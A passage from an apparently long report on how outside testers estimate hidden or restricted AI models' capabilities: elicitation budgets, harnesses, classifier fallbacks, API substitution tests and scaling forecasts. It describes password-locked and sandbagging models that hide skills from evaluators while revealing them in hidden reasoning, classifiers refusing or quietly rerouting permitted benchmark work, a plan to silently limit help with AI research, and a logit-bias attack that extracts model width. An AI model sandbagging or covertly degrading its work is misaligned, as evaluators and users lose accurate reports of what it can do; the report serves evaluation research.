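The two gains come from the same runs and overlap, so adding them would count part of the improvement twice. The FrontierMath figure is rough because the researchers used only 12 problems and the gain varied widely between models. On a separate set of 71 hacking challenges, all ten models tested, including Mythos Preview, were still improving at 50 million tokens. The usual budget may therefore be adequate for testing a model's medical answers but much too small for testing its hacking.

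Resubmitting raised scores partly because the researchers counted a run as a success if any answer in it was right. On most benchmarks, scores were lower when they counted only the first or last answer. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmitting added 25 points when the model was told after each try whether it was correct, and nine points when it wasn't told. The larger gain applies mainly to tasks where the user can check each attempt, as with exploits.

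The harness can matter as much as the budget. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, ran five models in three harnesses on GAIA, a set of general-assistant tasks that involve browsing the web and reading files. On the harder tasks, the accuracy of Anthropic's Opus 4.7 differed by 28 points between the best and worst harness, or by 14 if runs spoiled by a software fault are counted as wrong instead of excluded. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 varied by only six points.

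On the harder tasks, Opus, the strongest of three Anthropic models, gained more from a structured harness than the other two did, although Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on the harness. One of the harnesses had different tools, which may explain part of the gap. McFadyen and colleagues similarly found that newer models usually reached higher scores with large budgets. If both patterns hold, testers who keep the same harness and budget will underestimate new models by more than they underestimated old ones.

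### Whether locked models resemble real ones

Neither Starace nor McFadyen and colleagues knew the most their models could do, so they could measure only how much one set-up missed compared with another. In the locked-model experiments, the maximum is known, but the researchers added the lock themselves. Whether the results apply to a withheld model depends on how closely that lock resembles whatever hides a capability in practice.

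There are good reasons to think real capabilities are harder to recover. Greenblatt and colleagues trained their locked models to give strong answers whenever the password was present, which may have made the skill unusually easy to recover. A skill that a developer has never tried to bring out may take much more work. To test whether their locks were too easy to undo, the researchers also trained some very small models to be locked from the start. Unlocking these took two to four times as many examples, though still not many.

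Two studies from 2026 tried stronger locks on larger models than those used in 2024. Finke and colleagues tested whether a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters, from the Chinese company Alibaba, would report flaws in code that a weaker model usually missed. The original model reported 71% of them. An ordinary password-locked version reported under 1% by default, 39% after ten rounds of questioning by the weaker model, and 61% after brief training on the weaker model's answers.

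The team then built a version to resist elicitation. It reported none of the difficult flaws under any of the prompts, and no more than 8% after the same brief training, but it still identified them in its hidden reasoning about as often as the original. An evaluator who saw only the answers would have concluded that the model could not find the flaws. Longer training on unrelated conversations raised the share it reported to 40%.

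The same experiment shows a risk of testing by training. When Finke and colleagues trained the original, unlocked model on the weaker model's answers, the share of difficult flaws it reported fell from 71% to 24%. An evaluator with poor training material could make a capable model worse and mistake its weakened performance for its original capability.

*Exploration Hacking* (2026) reports a similar difference between training methods on a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters. Training on worked programming answers fully restored even a strongly locked capability, while reinforcement learning did not. The answers came from a smaller model, so an evaluator does not need a source as capable as the model under test. But for a capability beyond both human experts and weaker models, there may be no answers to train on.

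Real sandbagging might also be easier to detect than Cedar's. The red team trained Cedar to imitate a weaker model directly, so it never had to work out when to fail or how to make its failures convincing. Taylor and colleagues think a model without such training might have to reason about those choices, and might reveal that it was sandbagging. They think today's models probably could not reliably avoid detection without being trained to, but say they cannot offer strong assurances.

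The experiments more closely resemble a case in which a developer hides a capability on purpose. Greenblatt and colleagues mention Volkswagen, which concealed its cars' high emissions. A company that wanted to mislead auditors could train its model much as the red team trained Cedar, and auditors limited to prompts would probably do no better than the blue team. In the more ordinary case, where a tester has a small budget and a basic harness, the gains that Starace and McFadyen and colleagues measured are a better guide to how much the tester may have missed.

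## Testing the version that the public can reach

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, and several independent testers began scoring it. They could all send it prompts, but a different model answered some of them, and others got no answer. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, compares how four of the testers handled this.

### How a flagged request reaches another model

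Anthropic used classifiers to detect questions about hacking, biology, chemistry and AI engineering. In the company's own apps, including its coding program Claude Code, the weaker Opus 4.8 answered the flagged requests. Claude Code recorded the switch in a separate log, so a tester who read only the answers could not tell which model had written them. Customers using the API got a refusal instead, and could retry the request on Opus 4.8 or count it as a failure.

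According to Anthropic's API documentation, *Refusals and fallback*, a classifier can intervene partway through an answer. If the customer is receiving the text as the model writes it, a second model continues from what the first has written. Otherwise, the second model starts the answer again. For about an hour afterwards, the system can send later requests in the same conversation straight to the second model. In a long task, one flagged step near the start may therefore leave most of the work to the weaker model.

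Testers can also trigger refusals by accident. One of the classifiers' categories covers requests for the model's internal reasoning, including prompts that tell it to fill in a scratchpad before answering. Many harnesses written for older models include this instruction. Anthropic recommends no fallback model for this category, so the tester has to rewrite the prompt.

### How testers scored the refusals

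With Anthropic's support, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that ranks AI models, tested Fable 5 before its launch. It turned on the fallback to Opus 4.8 and published a blended score of 64.9 on its Intelligence Index, the highest of any model at the time. It reported that Opus 4.8 took over on about 8% of tasks, most of them science questions, but on only 2% in a test of office work. The blended score is useful to a customer who plans to use the same fallback, but it measures the two models working together.

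Vals AI, which tests models on professional work, also used the fallback. Its *Claude Fable 5* (2026) attributes this to a high rate of refusals, especially on questions about biology and hacking. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the company also calculated scores that counted each refusal as a failure. Fable 5's score on the company's overall index hardly changed, going from about 75.1% to 74.9%. But its accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 93.18% to 55.56%, which moved it from second place to 94th.

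Agents' Last Exam, which tests models on long professional tasks, ran Fable 5 in Claude Code and separated the tasks the model completed alone from those in which Opus 4.8 took part. The ARC Prize Foundation did not run its verified ARC-AGI reasoning tests on Fable 5 because it sends its private puzzles only to providers that agree to retain no data, and Anthropic required all users to let it keep their prompts and the model's outputs for 30 days.

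The software company Tessl left refused tasks out of its comparison of Fable 5 and Opus 4.8. On the 917 tasks that both models completed, Fable 5 averaged 92.9 points and Opus 4.8 averaged 92.0. Fable 5 refused another 26 tasks that Opus 4.8 finished. If those count as zeros, Fable 5's average over all 943 tasks falls to about 90.3. Opus 4.8 would then have the higher average, provided it did about as well on the extra 26 tasks as on the rest. Both comparisons are useful to a reader choosing between the models.

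### What the scores imply about Fable 5 alone

The two GPQA figures put limits on Fable 5's own accuracy if Vals AI calculated both from the same set of answers. In that case, Fable 5 answered 55.56% of the questions correctly, and Opus 4.8 added the remaining 37.62 points. Opus 4.8 could have earned points only on questions that Fable 5 refused, so Fable 5 must have refused at least 37.62% of the set. It cannot have refused more than 44.44%, because it answered the other 55.56% correctly.

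Call the refused share *r*, and let *A* be the accuracy Fable 5 would have had if it had answered everything. Then:

55.56% ≤ *A* ≤ 55.56% + *r*

The lower bound assumes that Fable 5 would have got every refused question wrong, and the upper bound that it would have got every one right. Given the limits on *r*, the upper bound lies between 93.18% and 100%.

The truth is probably near the top of that range. Fable 5 was right on at least 89% of the questions it answered, and even the weaker Opus 4.8 was right on at least 85% of those Fable 5 refused. Anthropic's figure of 94%, which Zvi repeats in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, is therefore believable, but Vals AI's results would fit a true accuracy of 88% just as well. The limits are also less exact if the two scores came from separate runs, since Vals AI gives a margin of 1.94 points on the higher one. Vals AI's page for Fable 5 lists only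 the 93.18% score, with a note that the fallback affected GPQA and other tests.

The same reasoning works when a tester publishes only a blended score. Fable 5 got 53% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, but Opus 4.8 answered 9% of the questions. Opus 4.8 could have added anything from zero to nine points, so Fable 5's own correct answers made up between 44% and 53% of the test. If Fable 5 had answered every question itself, it could have scored anywhere from 44% to 62%. Opus 4.8 scored about 46% by itself, so the published figures do not prove that Fable 5 was the better model, although it would be very surprising if it weren't.

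Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gives more detail on the model's successor, released in September. Vals AI ran Fable 5.1 with Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 as fallbacks, and for some tests reported how many tasks the fallbacks had helped with. The last column of the table shows how accurate the Fable model could have been if it had done every task itself.

| Test | Model | With fallback | Refusals as failures | Share with fallback | Possible accuracy alone |
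| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPQA Diamond | Fable 5 | 93.2% | 55.6% | 38% to 44% | 56% to 100% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Fable 5 | 53% | not published | 9% | 44% to 62% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Fable 5.1 | 85.0% | 79.0% | 9% | 79% to 88% |
| SRE Bench | Fable 5.1 | 22.9% | 10.7% | 74% | 11% to 85% |

On Terminal-Bench, which consists of command-line tasks, the range is narrow enough to be useful. On SRE Bench it is almost useless, because the fallback models helped with 195 of the 262 tasks. The percentages imply that Fable 5.1 passed 28 of the 67 tasks it did alone (42%), but only 32 of the 195 it did with help (16%). The Opus models that helped may be much worse at this kind of work, or the classifiers may have tended to flag harder tasks. Vals AI could check by running an Opus model alone on the 67 unflagged tasks. If it passed far more than 16% of them, the flagged tasks were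 probably harder.

In the extreme case, a public score contains no information about the new model. According to Zvi, the classifiers blocked Fable 5 from the tasks in ProgramBench, a programming test on which Anthropic reported scores of 84% to 93% for the restricted Mythos 5. With the fallback on, an outsider who ran ProgramBench on "Fable 5" would have measured Opus 4.8.

### A discrepancy in Agents' Last Exam

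The results for Agents' Last Exam do not quite fit together. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it completed alone, the pass rate on tasks diverted to Opus 4.8 was 17.6%, and the combined rate was 22.0%. Sun, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Last Exam*, give the same combined rate. If *w* is the share of tasks diverted, the combined rate should be a weighted average:

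22.0 = 17.6*w* + 22.8(1 − *w*)

Solving this gives *w* = 0.8/5.2, or about 15%. Allowing for rounding, *w* could be between 13% and 17%. Yet the testers reportedly said that Fable 5 had refused about 35% of the tasks.

The disagreement amounts to only about one and a half tasks. If 35% of tasks were diverted, the combined rate would be 21.0%, one point below the published figure, on a public test of 152 tasks. Nine passes on 51 diverted tasks and 23 on the other 101 would match both separate rates. In that case, 34% of tasks would have been diverted and the combined rate would be 21.1%.

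The published 22.0% corresponds to 33.5 tasks passed, and the half task suggests an average over repeated runs. Sun and colleagues did repeat some runs, so the combined figure may be an average while the split between the two models comes from a single run. "Refused" and "diverted" might also mean different things. For example, the testers may have counted a task as refused whenever a classifier interrupted any part of it. Readers would need the task-by-task logs to tell which explanation, if either, is correct.

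With so few tasks, the five-point gap between the two groups could easily be chance, so it doesn't show that Fable 5 is better than Opus 4.8 at professional work. Running each model on the whole test gives a better comparison. Opus 4.8 in Claude Code passed 15.8% and Fable 5 passed 22.0%, although Opus 4.8 contributed to Fable 5's score.

### The harness and the score

Even when one model gives all the answers, its score depends on the harness. On the day OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra launched, ARC Prize published two scores for it on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small game-like environments whose rules the player has to work out (*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*). Astra scored 62.7% in the standard harness, which is the same for every company's models. It scored 99.9% in a second harness, which used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view during a long session.

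ARC Prize treats the lower figure as the one to compare with other models' scores. The higher one is more informative for estimating capability, because an outsider with only the standard harness would have concluded that Astra failed more than a third of the test. But a reader who compared Astra's 99.9% with another model's score in the standard harness could exaggerate the difference between them, since the other model might also have improved with tools suited to it.

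The two organisations had already argued about this over an earlier model. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that ARC Prize measured GPT-5.6 Sol at 7.8% and Anthropic's Opus 5 at 30.2%. OpenAI replied that Sol could beat Opus 5 with OpenAI's latest API and two more settings. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, François Chollet, who created the ARC tests, responded that testers may use general settings open to all API users but not a harness made for the test. He acknowledged that using different settings for different companies creates a parity problem, but he considers it acceptable if the tester reports the settings and the cost.

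The developer's own harness is not always the best one for its model. On Agents' Last Exam, Anthropic's Opus 4.7 passed 13.2% of tasks in Claude Code and 20.4% in Cursor, a coding program from another company. But Sun and colleagues found that the choice of model mattered about three times as much as the choice among well-built harnesses.

With Fable models, the harness can also change how often the classifiers intervene. LatchBio's *When it answers, Fable 5.1 is strong* reports refusal rates of 49.3% in one harness and 16.8% in another on tests of biological data analysis. On most of its tests, more than half of the refusals came after the model had started work, typically after it had run four commands. The rates may differ partly because different harnesses give the model, and therefore the classifiers, different material.

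Refusal rates can be just as hard to generalize from one test to another. Vals AI reported that Fable 5 refused nearly every question about hacking, but in Endor Labs' *Claude Fable 5 Mythos grade hype* it attempted all 200 security-related coding tasks. In that first run, which used Claude Code, 59.8% of its solutions worked and 19.0% passed the security tests. Endor Labs' *Claude Fable 5 take two* reports very different results from a later run in Cursor. It also says that the model had reproduced known fixes from memory in many of the first run's tasks, and that the company now tries to detect and remove such fixes.

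### Whether a model has changed

Outsiders who test a model one month and rely on the result the next assume that the model has stayed the same. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, compared the March and June 2023 versions of two of the models behind ChatGPT. The result that drew the most attention was that GPT-4's accuracy when asked whether numbers were prime fell from 97.6% to 2.4%. The share of its programs that ran without editing also fell, from 52% to 10%.

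Narayanan and Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, objected in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (2023) that readers were taking the study's measurements of behaviour as evidence about capability. All the numbers in the first test were prime. When Narayanan and Kapoor tried composite numbers, they found that neither version was really checking, since the March version tended to call every number prime and the June version tended to call every number composite. Many of the programs written by the June version failed because the model had started putting formatting marks around its code, and the original researchers ran the code without removing them.

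Chen and colleagues later revised the test to include equal numbers of primes and composites. GPT-4 then scored 84% in March and 51% in June. A model that always gives the same answer would score 50%, so the June figure fits Narayanan and Kapoor's explanation well, but the March figure fits it less well. The June version had also become less likely to reason step by step when prompted to. It may have kept the ability and needed a different prompt, but anyone whose software depended on the old prompt still got worse results.

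In a newer example, Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026) reported that the model scored 65.5%, give or take 6.2 points, on a software engineering test in June. After Anthropic suspended the model and re-released it with a new classifier, Mercor repeated the test and got 54.8%. If the second score has a similar margin, the drop of nearly 11 points is slightly more than chance would usually produce. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* shows that almost all of the loss came in tasks that involve diagnosing faults from a running system's records, where the score fell from 69.7% to 50.3%. On a separate test of professional work, the model solved 243 of 480 tasks, compared with 246 before.

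A weaker underlying model would probably have done worse on a wider range of tasks. A classifier that mistakes fault-finding for hacking seems a more likely explanation, though Mercor's scores alone cannot prove it. Someone comparing only the two overall scores might have concluded that Anthropic had replaced the model.

Even without a new classifier, a model's behaviour can change while its name stays the same. *Claude Opus 4.8がnerfされた可能性の検証v2*, a Japanese user's essay on a suspected decline in Opus 4.8, argues that there is too little evidence to say Anthropic secretly changed the weights. It lists other possible causes, including the system prompt in Anthropic's chat app, the default level of reasoning effort, how Claude Code shortens old conversations and the version of the program. A tester who uses the API directly, with fixed settings, can rule out several of these.

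### Checking which model answers

Anthropic's API reports which model wrote each answer, so an outsider can check whether it was Fable 5 or Opus 4.8. This check is reliable only if the company reports every intervention, and at first it did not plan to. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes a passage from the model's system card in which Anthropic said it would, without telling users, limit the model's effectiveness on requests to help build frontier language models. According to Zvi, the company estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

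Researchers protested, and within two days of the launch Anthropic said it would make the limits visible. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's apology for making "the wrong tradeoff". Flagged requests would now go visibly to Opus 4.8, as flagged requests about hacking and biology already did. Under the original policy, an outsider testing Fable 5's skill at AI research could have recorded a low score without any sign that Anthropic had caused it.

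Statistical tests can check an API without relying on its labels. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) asked whether companies that host Meta's Llama models were really running the models Meta had released. A host can save money by quantizing a model (storing its weights less precisely), which can slightly change its answers. Language models normally vary their answers, so one odd answer doesn't prove that a host has changed the model, and the researchers compared whole collections of answers instead.

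The tester sends the same prompts many times to the API and to a trusted copy of the model, and then measures how similar the answers are. One simple measure counts the positions at which two answers have the same text. The test statistic, known as the squared maximum mean discrepancy, combines three averages:

MMD² = (similarity within the API's answers) + (similarity within the trusted copy's answers) − 2 × (similarity between the two)

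Suppose two answers from the API match at 60% of positions on average, and so do two answers from the trusted copy. If an answer from the API also matches one from the trusted copy at 60% of positions on average, the result is zero. If they match at only 50%, the result is 0.2. The tester then works out how often a value that large would occur by chance if both sets of answers came from the same model.

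With an average of ten answers per prompt, the test had a median power (the chance of detecting a real difference) of 77.4% across the kinds of alteration the researchers tried. They applied it to 31 commercial services in the summer of 2024, and 11 gave answers that differed detectably from those of Meta's released weights. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate would flag only one or two of the 31 by chance. The result does not show whether the 11 services were worse or why they differed.

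Substitution is harder to detect when a provider does it only some of the time. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) studied providers that send a random share of requests to a cheaper model. They found that text-only tests performed poorly on such mixtures and on subtle changes such as quantization. If a provider diverts a random share *q* of requests, the squared maximum mean discrepancy (MMD²) between the expected and actual outputs falls to *q*² times its value under complete substitution, so diverting one request in ten makes the signal a hundred times smaller.

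Changes to a model are much easier to detect with access to token probabilities. Chauvin and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, requested a single token at a time and averaged the probabilities that the API reported. This method could detect a change as small as one step of further training, at about a thousandth of the cost of earlier methods. However, many providers of the strongest models do not give this grey-box access.

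*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes another black-box method, which compares an API with an authentic copy of the model running on the tester's own computer. The queries look like ordinary use, so a provider can't easily recognise the test and switch to the real model during it. But nobody outside Anthropic has a copy of Fable 5. Outsiders can compare the API's answers with its earlier ones instead, which may show that something has changed but not whether the model was originally the advertised one.

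Outsiders could test the fallback more thoroughly, because Anthropic also sells Opus 4.8 separately. A tester could collect Opus 4.8's answers to a set of prompts and compare them with the answers labeled as Opus 4.8's in the Fable API. A match would support the label. The tester could also use this method to look for unannounced diversion to Opus 4.8, provided the prompts triggered it.

Buying access through a reseller adds another problem, because the model may not be the one advertised. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) examines unofficial services that offer access to well-known models, often to people who cannot pay for or reach the official ones. The researchers found 17 such services used in 187 academic papers. They tested three in depth, and the model failed an identity check in nearly half the trials. Some published findings about well-known models may therefore be based on tests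 of other models.

### Practical obstacles

Sun and colleagues' runs of Fable 5 in Claude Code cost about $2,400 in API fees, compared with $570 for GPT-5.5 in Codex, OpenAI's equivalent. Each public task can take hours, so few outsiders could afford to repeat the test often. Running too many tasks at once can also lower the score, because if a tester reaches the fallback model's rate limit, the API returns the original refusal instead.

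In June, according to Anthropic's documentation, a refusal that arrived before any output was free and did not count toward rate limits. The company now counts all such refusals toward those limits and charges for those in some categories, including biology, to discourage large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards. Researchers who want to measure how often the classifiers block harmless biology questions therefore have to pay for each block. Inspect, free testing software from UK AISI, the institute that led the auditing games, makes refusals easier to count by recording the reason for each one. It also lets testers choose whether to use a fallback.

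Testers may also have very little time. The government's directive cut off access to Fable 5 three days after its launch. When ARC Prize tested Opus 5 in July, it ran ARC-AGI-3 at only one of the model's reasoning settings because the testing window was short (ARC Prize, *Claude Opus 5*, 2026). The model might have scored higher than the reported 30.2% at the maximum setting.

The tests change as well as the models. Fable 5 scored 64.9 on Artificial Analysis's index at launch. A week later, when nobody could use the model any longer, Artificial Analysis gave it 60 on a revised index. In September, it listed the model at 62. Snorkel AI, which helped to fund Agents' Last Exam, now shows a leading pass rate of 45.9% on a later version of the exam, which has 122 tasks. The leading pass rate on the original version was 24.0%, but comparing the two would overstate how much models have improved.

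*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) warns that an audit's findings can become misleading within days or weeks as companies adjust their systems. It recommends that auditors state the conditions under which a result holds and monitor APIs automatically for changes. An outsider can do this on a smaller scale by saving the date, model name, settings and full responses, and by repeating a small fixed set of prompts before relying on an old score.

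When a developer retains the prompts sent to its model, anyone with private test questions must either risk the questions ending up in a later model's training data or go without a score. Anthropic has since offered some customers a temporary arrangement under which it retains nothing. Anthropic's *Covered models* limits this arrangement to eligible organisations' own internal business uses, which might not include testing a model and publishing the results.

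The terms of use can discourage testing too. Anthropic's terms prohibit using Claude to develop competing models, and someone studying its skill at AI research may send similar requests. Tests of hacking or chemistry can also resemble misuse. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) reported in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that some researchers feared losing their accounts or facing legal action for this kind of work. They asked companies to promise to protect good-faith research. Brundage and colleagues make a similar recommendation to governments and developers. Such a promise would protect the researcher's account, but the classifiers would still block the questions unless the developer agreed to turn the classifiers off.

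## Estimating a hidden model from size, scaling trends and disclosed figures

When outsiders can't test a model on the questions that matter, they can still look for indirect evidence of its capability by estimating its size, extending the trend set by earlier models, or interpreting figures the developer has disclosed.

### Inferring a model's size

OpenAI offered four GPT-3 models through its API, called Ada, Babbage, Curie and Davinci, without giving their sizes. But its GPT-3 paper had reported benchmark scores for eight models of known size. In 2021 EleutherAI, a volunteer research group, ran the API models on the same benchmarks and looked for the closest matches to the published scores. The table shows two of the benchmarks. LAMBADA measures how well a model predicts the last word of a passage (lower perplexity is better), and HellaSwag measures how often it chooses the most plausible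 ending.

| API model | LAMBADA perplexity | HellaSwag | Closest published model | Its LAMBADA perplexity | Its HellaSwag |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ada | 9.95 | 43.4% | 350 million parameters | 9.09 | 43.6% |
| Babbage | 5.58 | 54.5% | 1.3 billion | 5.44 | 54.7% |
| Curie | 4.00 | 68.5% | 6.7 billion | 4.00 | 67.4% |
| Davinci | 2.97 | 78.1% | 175 billion | 3.00 | 78.9% |

Curie's accuracy on LAMBADA was slightly closer to that of the 2.7-billion-parameter model, but its other results all point to 6.7 billion. EleutherAI called the evidence suggestive rather than ironclad, because OpenAI was probably still adjusting the API models and the two sets of tests differed in small ways. In its model card on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, EleutherAI also noted that GPT-3's training data may have included some test questions. That matters less here than usual, since it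 would have raised the scores of both the API models and the published ones.

In 2024 two groups found a way to measure part of a model's structure from its output. A language model represents the text so far as a list of *h* numbers, where *h* is the model's width. It multiplies this list by a fixed matrix **W** to get a score, called a logit, for each of the *l* tokens in its vocabulary:

logits = **W** × (internal state), where **W** has *l* rows and *h* columns

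The vocabulary is much larger than the width, *h*, so the logits can vary in only *h* independent ways. Suppose a model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a width of 4,096. A tester who collects 5,000 complete lists of logits will find that only 4,096 are independent and could calculate the rest from those. Counting the independent lists therefore gives the width.

APIs did not return complete lists, but some reported probabilities for the few most likely tokens and let customers raise any token's score, a setting called logit bias. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini and colleagues used this setting to push tokens into the reported list a few at a time, then corrected for the bias to rebuild the full list. For under $20, they found that Ada had a width of 1,024 and Babbage 2,048. OpenAI had published the same widths for its 350-million and 1.3-billion-parameter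 models, which strongly supports two of EleutherAI's four matches.

Carlini and colleagues also found the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a later model, but OpenAI asked them not to publish it. Finlayson and colleagues, who used the same bottleneck, estimated it at about 4,096. *Inferring the model dimension of API-protected LLMs* explains that width and number of layers roughly determine the size of a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token. A common approximation of the parameter count is 12 × layers × width². With a width of 4,096, 32 layers would imply about 6.4 billion parameters and 80 layers about 16 billion. A mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, could have the same width and be many times larger.

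After Carlini and colleagues disclosed the attack, OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to block it or make it more expensive. OpenAI, for example, stopped logit bias from affecting the probabilities its API returns. The researchers had also developed slower attacks for APIs that return no probabilities, but these attacks still require logit bias.

GPT-4 was the first OpenAI model whose parameter count the company did not disclose, according to The Decoder, and outsiders have since had to estimate size from rougher clues. Larger models take more computation per token, which tends to make them slower and more expensive. Epoch AI, a research institute, compared the price and speed of GPT-4o with those of GPT-4 and concluded that the newer model was about an eighth of the size. That would give it around 200 billion parameters, though Epoch AI warned that the figure could easily be off by a factor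 of two.

The profit margin is one source of error in estimating a model's size from its price and speed. Anthropic served Claude 3.5 Sonnet at about 60 tokens per second and charged $15 per million output tokens. Epoch AI calculated that a very efficient company might have broken even at that speed and price while running a model as big as the original GPT-4. Epoch thought Sonnet was significantly smaller because it assumed that Anthropic was charging well above cost. Speed also depends on the chips, the software and how many customers share them.

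Even a perfect estimate from price or speed would mostly reflect active parameters, the ones a model uses for each token. The larger of the two open-weight models that OpenAI released in 2025 has 117 billion parameters but uses only 5.1 billion for each token. The same year, OpenAI charged 25 times as much for GPT-5 as for its smallest variant, GPT-5 nano. If price were proportional to active parameters, GPT-5 would use 25 billion if nano used one billion, or 75 billion if nano used three billion. Outsiders can't easily check whether price is proportional or how many parameters nano uses.

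The number of obscure facts a model knows is another clue to its size, because the model has to store those facts in its parameters. In controlled experiments published in 2024, Allen-Zhu and Li found that language models could store about two bits of knowledge per parameter if they saw each fact 1,000 times in training. With 100 exposures, the capacity fell to about one bit. A tester who misjudges how often the facts appeared in a model's training data could therefore get its parameter count wrong by a factor of two. The tester also has to make sure the model is not looking the answers up.

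Even if outsiders knew a model's size, they could infer little from it about the model's capability. GPT-4o was generally better than the original GPT-4 despite being, on Epoch AI's estimate, much smaller. Training compute, the total calculation used to train a model, is a more natural measure of a developer's effort, but it can also mislead. Epoch AI concluded in 2025 that GPT-5 had probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, even though GPT-5 was clearly better at programming and mathematics. OpenAI had put more of its effort into post-training, the further training that follows pretraining on large amounts of text.

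### Extending the trend from smaller models

Size is a better guide when the models being compared differ in little else. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind described how a language model's average prediction error, or loss *L*, falls as the number of parameters *N* and the number of training tokens *D* increase:

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

*E* is the loss that would remain with a model of unlimited size and unlimited data. A developer can train several small models, fit the other constants to their results and predict the loss of a much larger one. Prediction is harder for an outsider who has only the small models' benchmark scores.

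Outsiders can test such a forecast with the GPT-3 scores that EleutherAI collected. Suppose OpenAI had published its results for models of up to 13 billion parameters but withheld those for its largest, 175-billion-parameter model. An outsider might have plotted the scores of the 1.3-billion and 13-billion models against the logarithm of size, drawn a straight line through them, and extended it to 175 billion.

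| Benchmark | 1.3 billion | 13 billion | Forecast for 175 billion | Actual score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LAMBADA accuracy | 63.6% | 72.5% | 82.5% | 76.2% |
| Winogrande | 58.7% | 67.9% | 78.3% | 70.2% |
| HellaSwag | 54.7% | 70.9% | 89.2% | 78.9% |
| PIQA | 75.1% | 78.5% | 82.3% | 81.0% |

All four forecasts are too high, one by more than ten points. A forecaster who noticed that the gains were shrinking and used only the 6.7-billion- and 13-billion-parameter models would still have predicted 84.6% on HellaSwag. The forecasts are too high partly because no score can exceed 100%, so a straight line has to fail eventually. OpenAI also trained all eight models on the same 300 billion tokens, so the data term in the scaling law did not shrink as the models grew.

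Without a set of smaller models from the same developer, an outsider has to estimate the inputs too. *GPT-4 Predictions*, a forecast of GPT-4 by an outsider, starts from Microsoft's announcement in May 2020 that it had built OpenAI a supercomputer with 10,000 graphics chips. It assumes that these were like the A100 chips in Selene, a supercomputer belonging to the chipmaker Nvidia, and uses a formula from researchers who had trained models there. The formula gives the training time in seconds:

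time ≈ 8*TP*/(*nX*)

Here *T* is the number of training tokens, *P* the number of parameters, *n* the number of chips and *X* the calculations each chip performs per second. If 10,000 chips each performed 140 trillion calculations per second for 100 days, *T* × *P* would be about 1.5 × 10²⁴. That is enough for one trillion parameters and 1.5 trillion tokens, or for 300 billion parameters and five trillion tokens. The estimate also depends on the type of chip, because the A100's predecessor had only 40% of its peak speed.

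Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) avoided some of these problems in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* by using the benchmark scores of around 100 public models from many developers. Models that scored well on one benchmark tended to score well on others, and three dimensions accounted for about 97% of the variation in scores. The first dimension roughly represents general ability, and the other two more specific skills such as reasoning and programming.

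Within a family of models, position on these dimensions rose steadily with the logarithm of training compute, though some families got more from the same compute than others. To predict a model's score on a new task, the researchers fitted an S-shaped curve:

predicted score = σ(*w*₁*S*₁ + *w*₂*S*₂ + *w*₃*S*₃ + *b*)

*S*₁ to *S*₃ are the model's positions on the three dimensions, *w*₁ to *w*₃ are how much each dimension matters for the task, *b* reflects how easy the task is, and σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)) keeps the result between 0 and 1. Ruan and colleagues used curves of this type to predict accurately how GPT-4 would do on tasks that require a model to act over several steps. They based the predictions on GPT-4's scores on simpler tests and the results of weaker models.

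The method can be used on a withheld model if its developer has published some scores on standard tests. An outsider can use those scores to place the model on the shared dimensions, then estimate a score the developer left out. This estimate assumes that the model has the usual mix of skills. GPT-6 Cyber, for example, which OpenAI built for security work, could be much better at hacking than its scores on general tests suggest.

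### Putting different benchmarks on one scale

The Epoch Capabilities Index uses a similar idea but reduces each model to a single number. Epoch AI assumes that a model's score on a benchmark depends on the model's capability *C*, the benchmark's difficulty *D* and a slope *a*, which describes how sharply scores rise with capability:

expected score = σ(*a*(*C* − *D*))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from a large table of results. It can compare two models that nobody has run on the same tests, as long as other models link those tests. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

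An outsider can apply the formula to a withheld model's published scores. Suppose results from public models show that benchmark A has a difficulty of 145 and a slope of 0.12, and that benchmark B has a difficulty of 160 and a slope of 0.10. The developer reports 80% on A and 40% on B. Solving for capability gives:

- from A: 145 + ln(0.8/0.2)/0.12 ≈ 156.6
- from B: 160 + ln(0.4/0.6)/0.10 ≈ 155.9

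The two results agree well and average about 156, so the model should score about 71% on a third benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.15. If the developer later reports 40%, either the model has an unusual weakness or somebody ran one of the tests differently.

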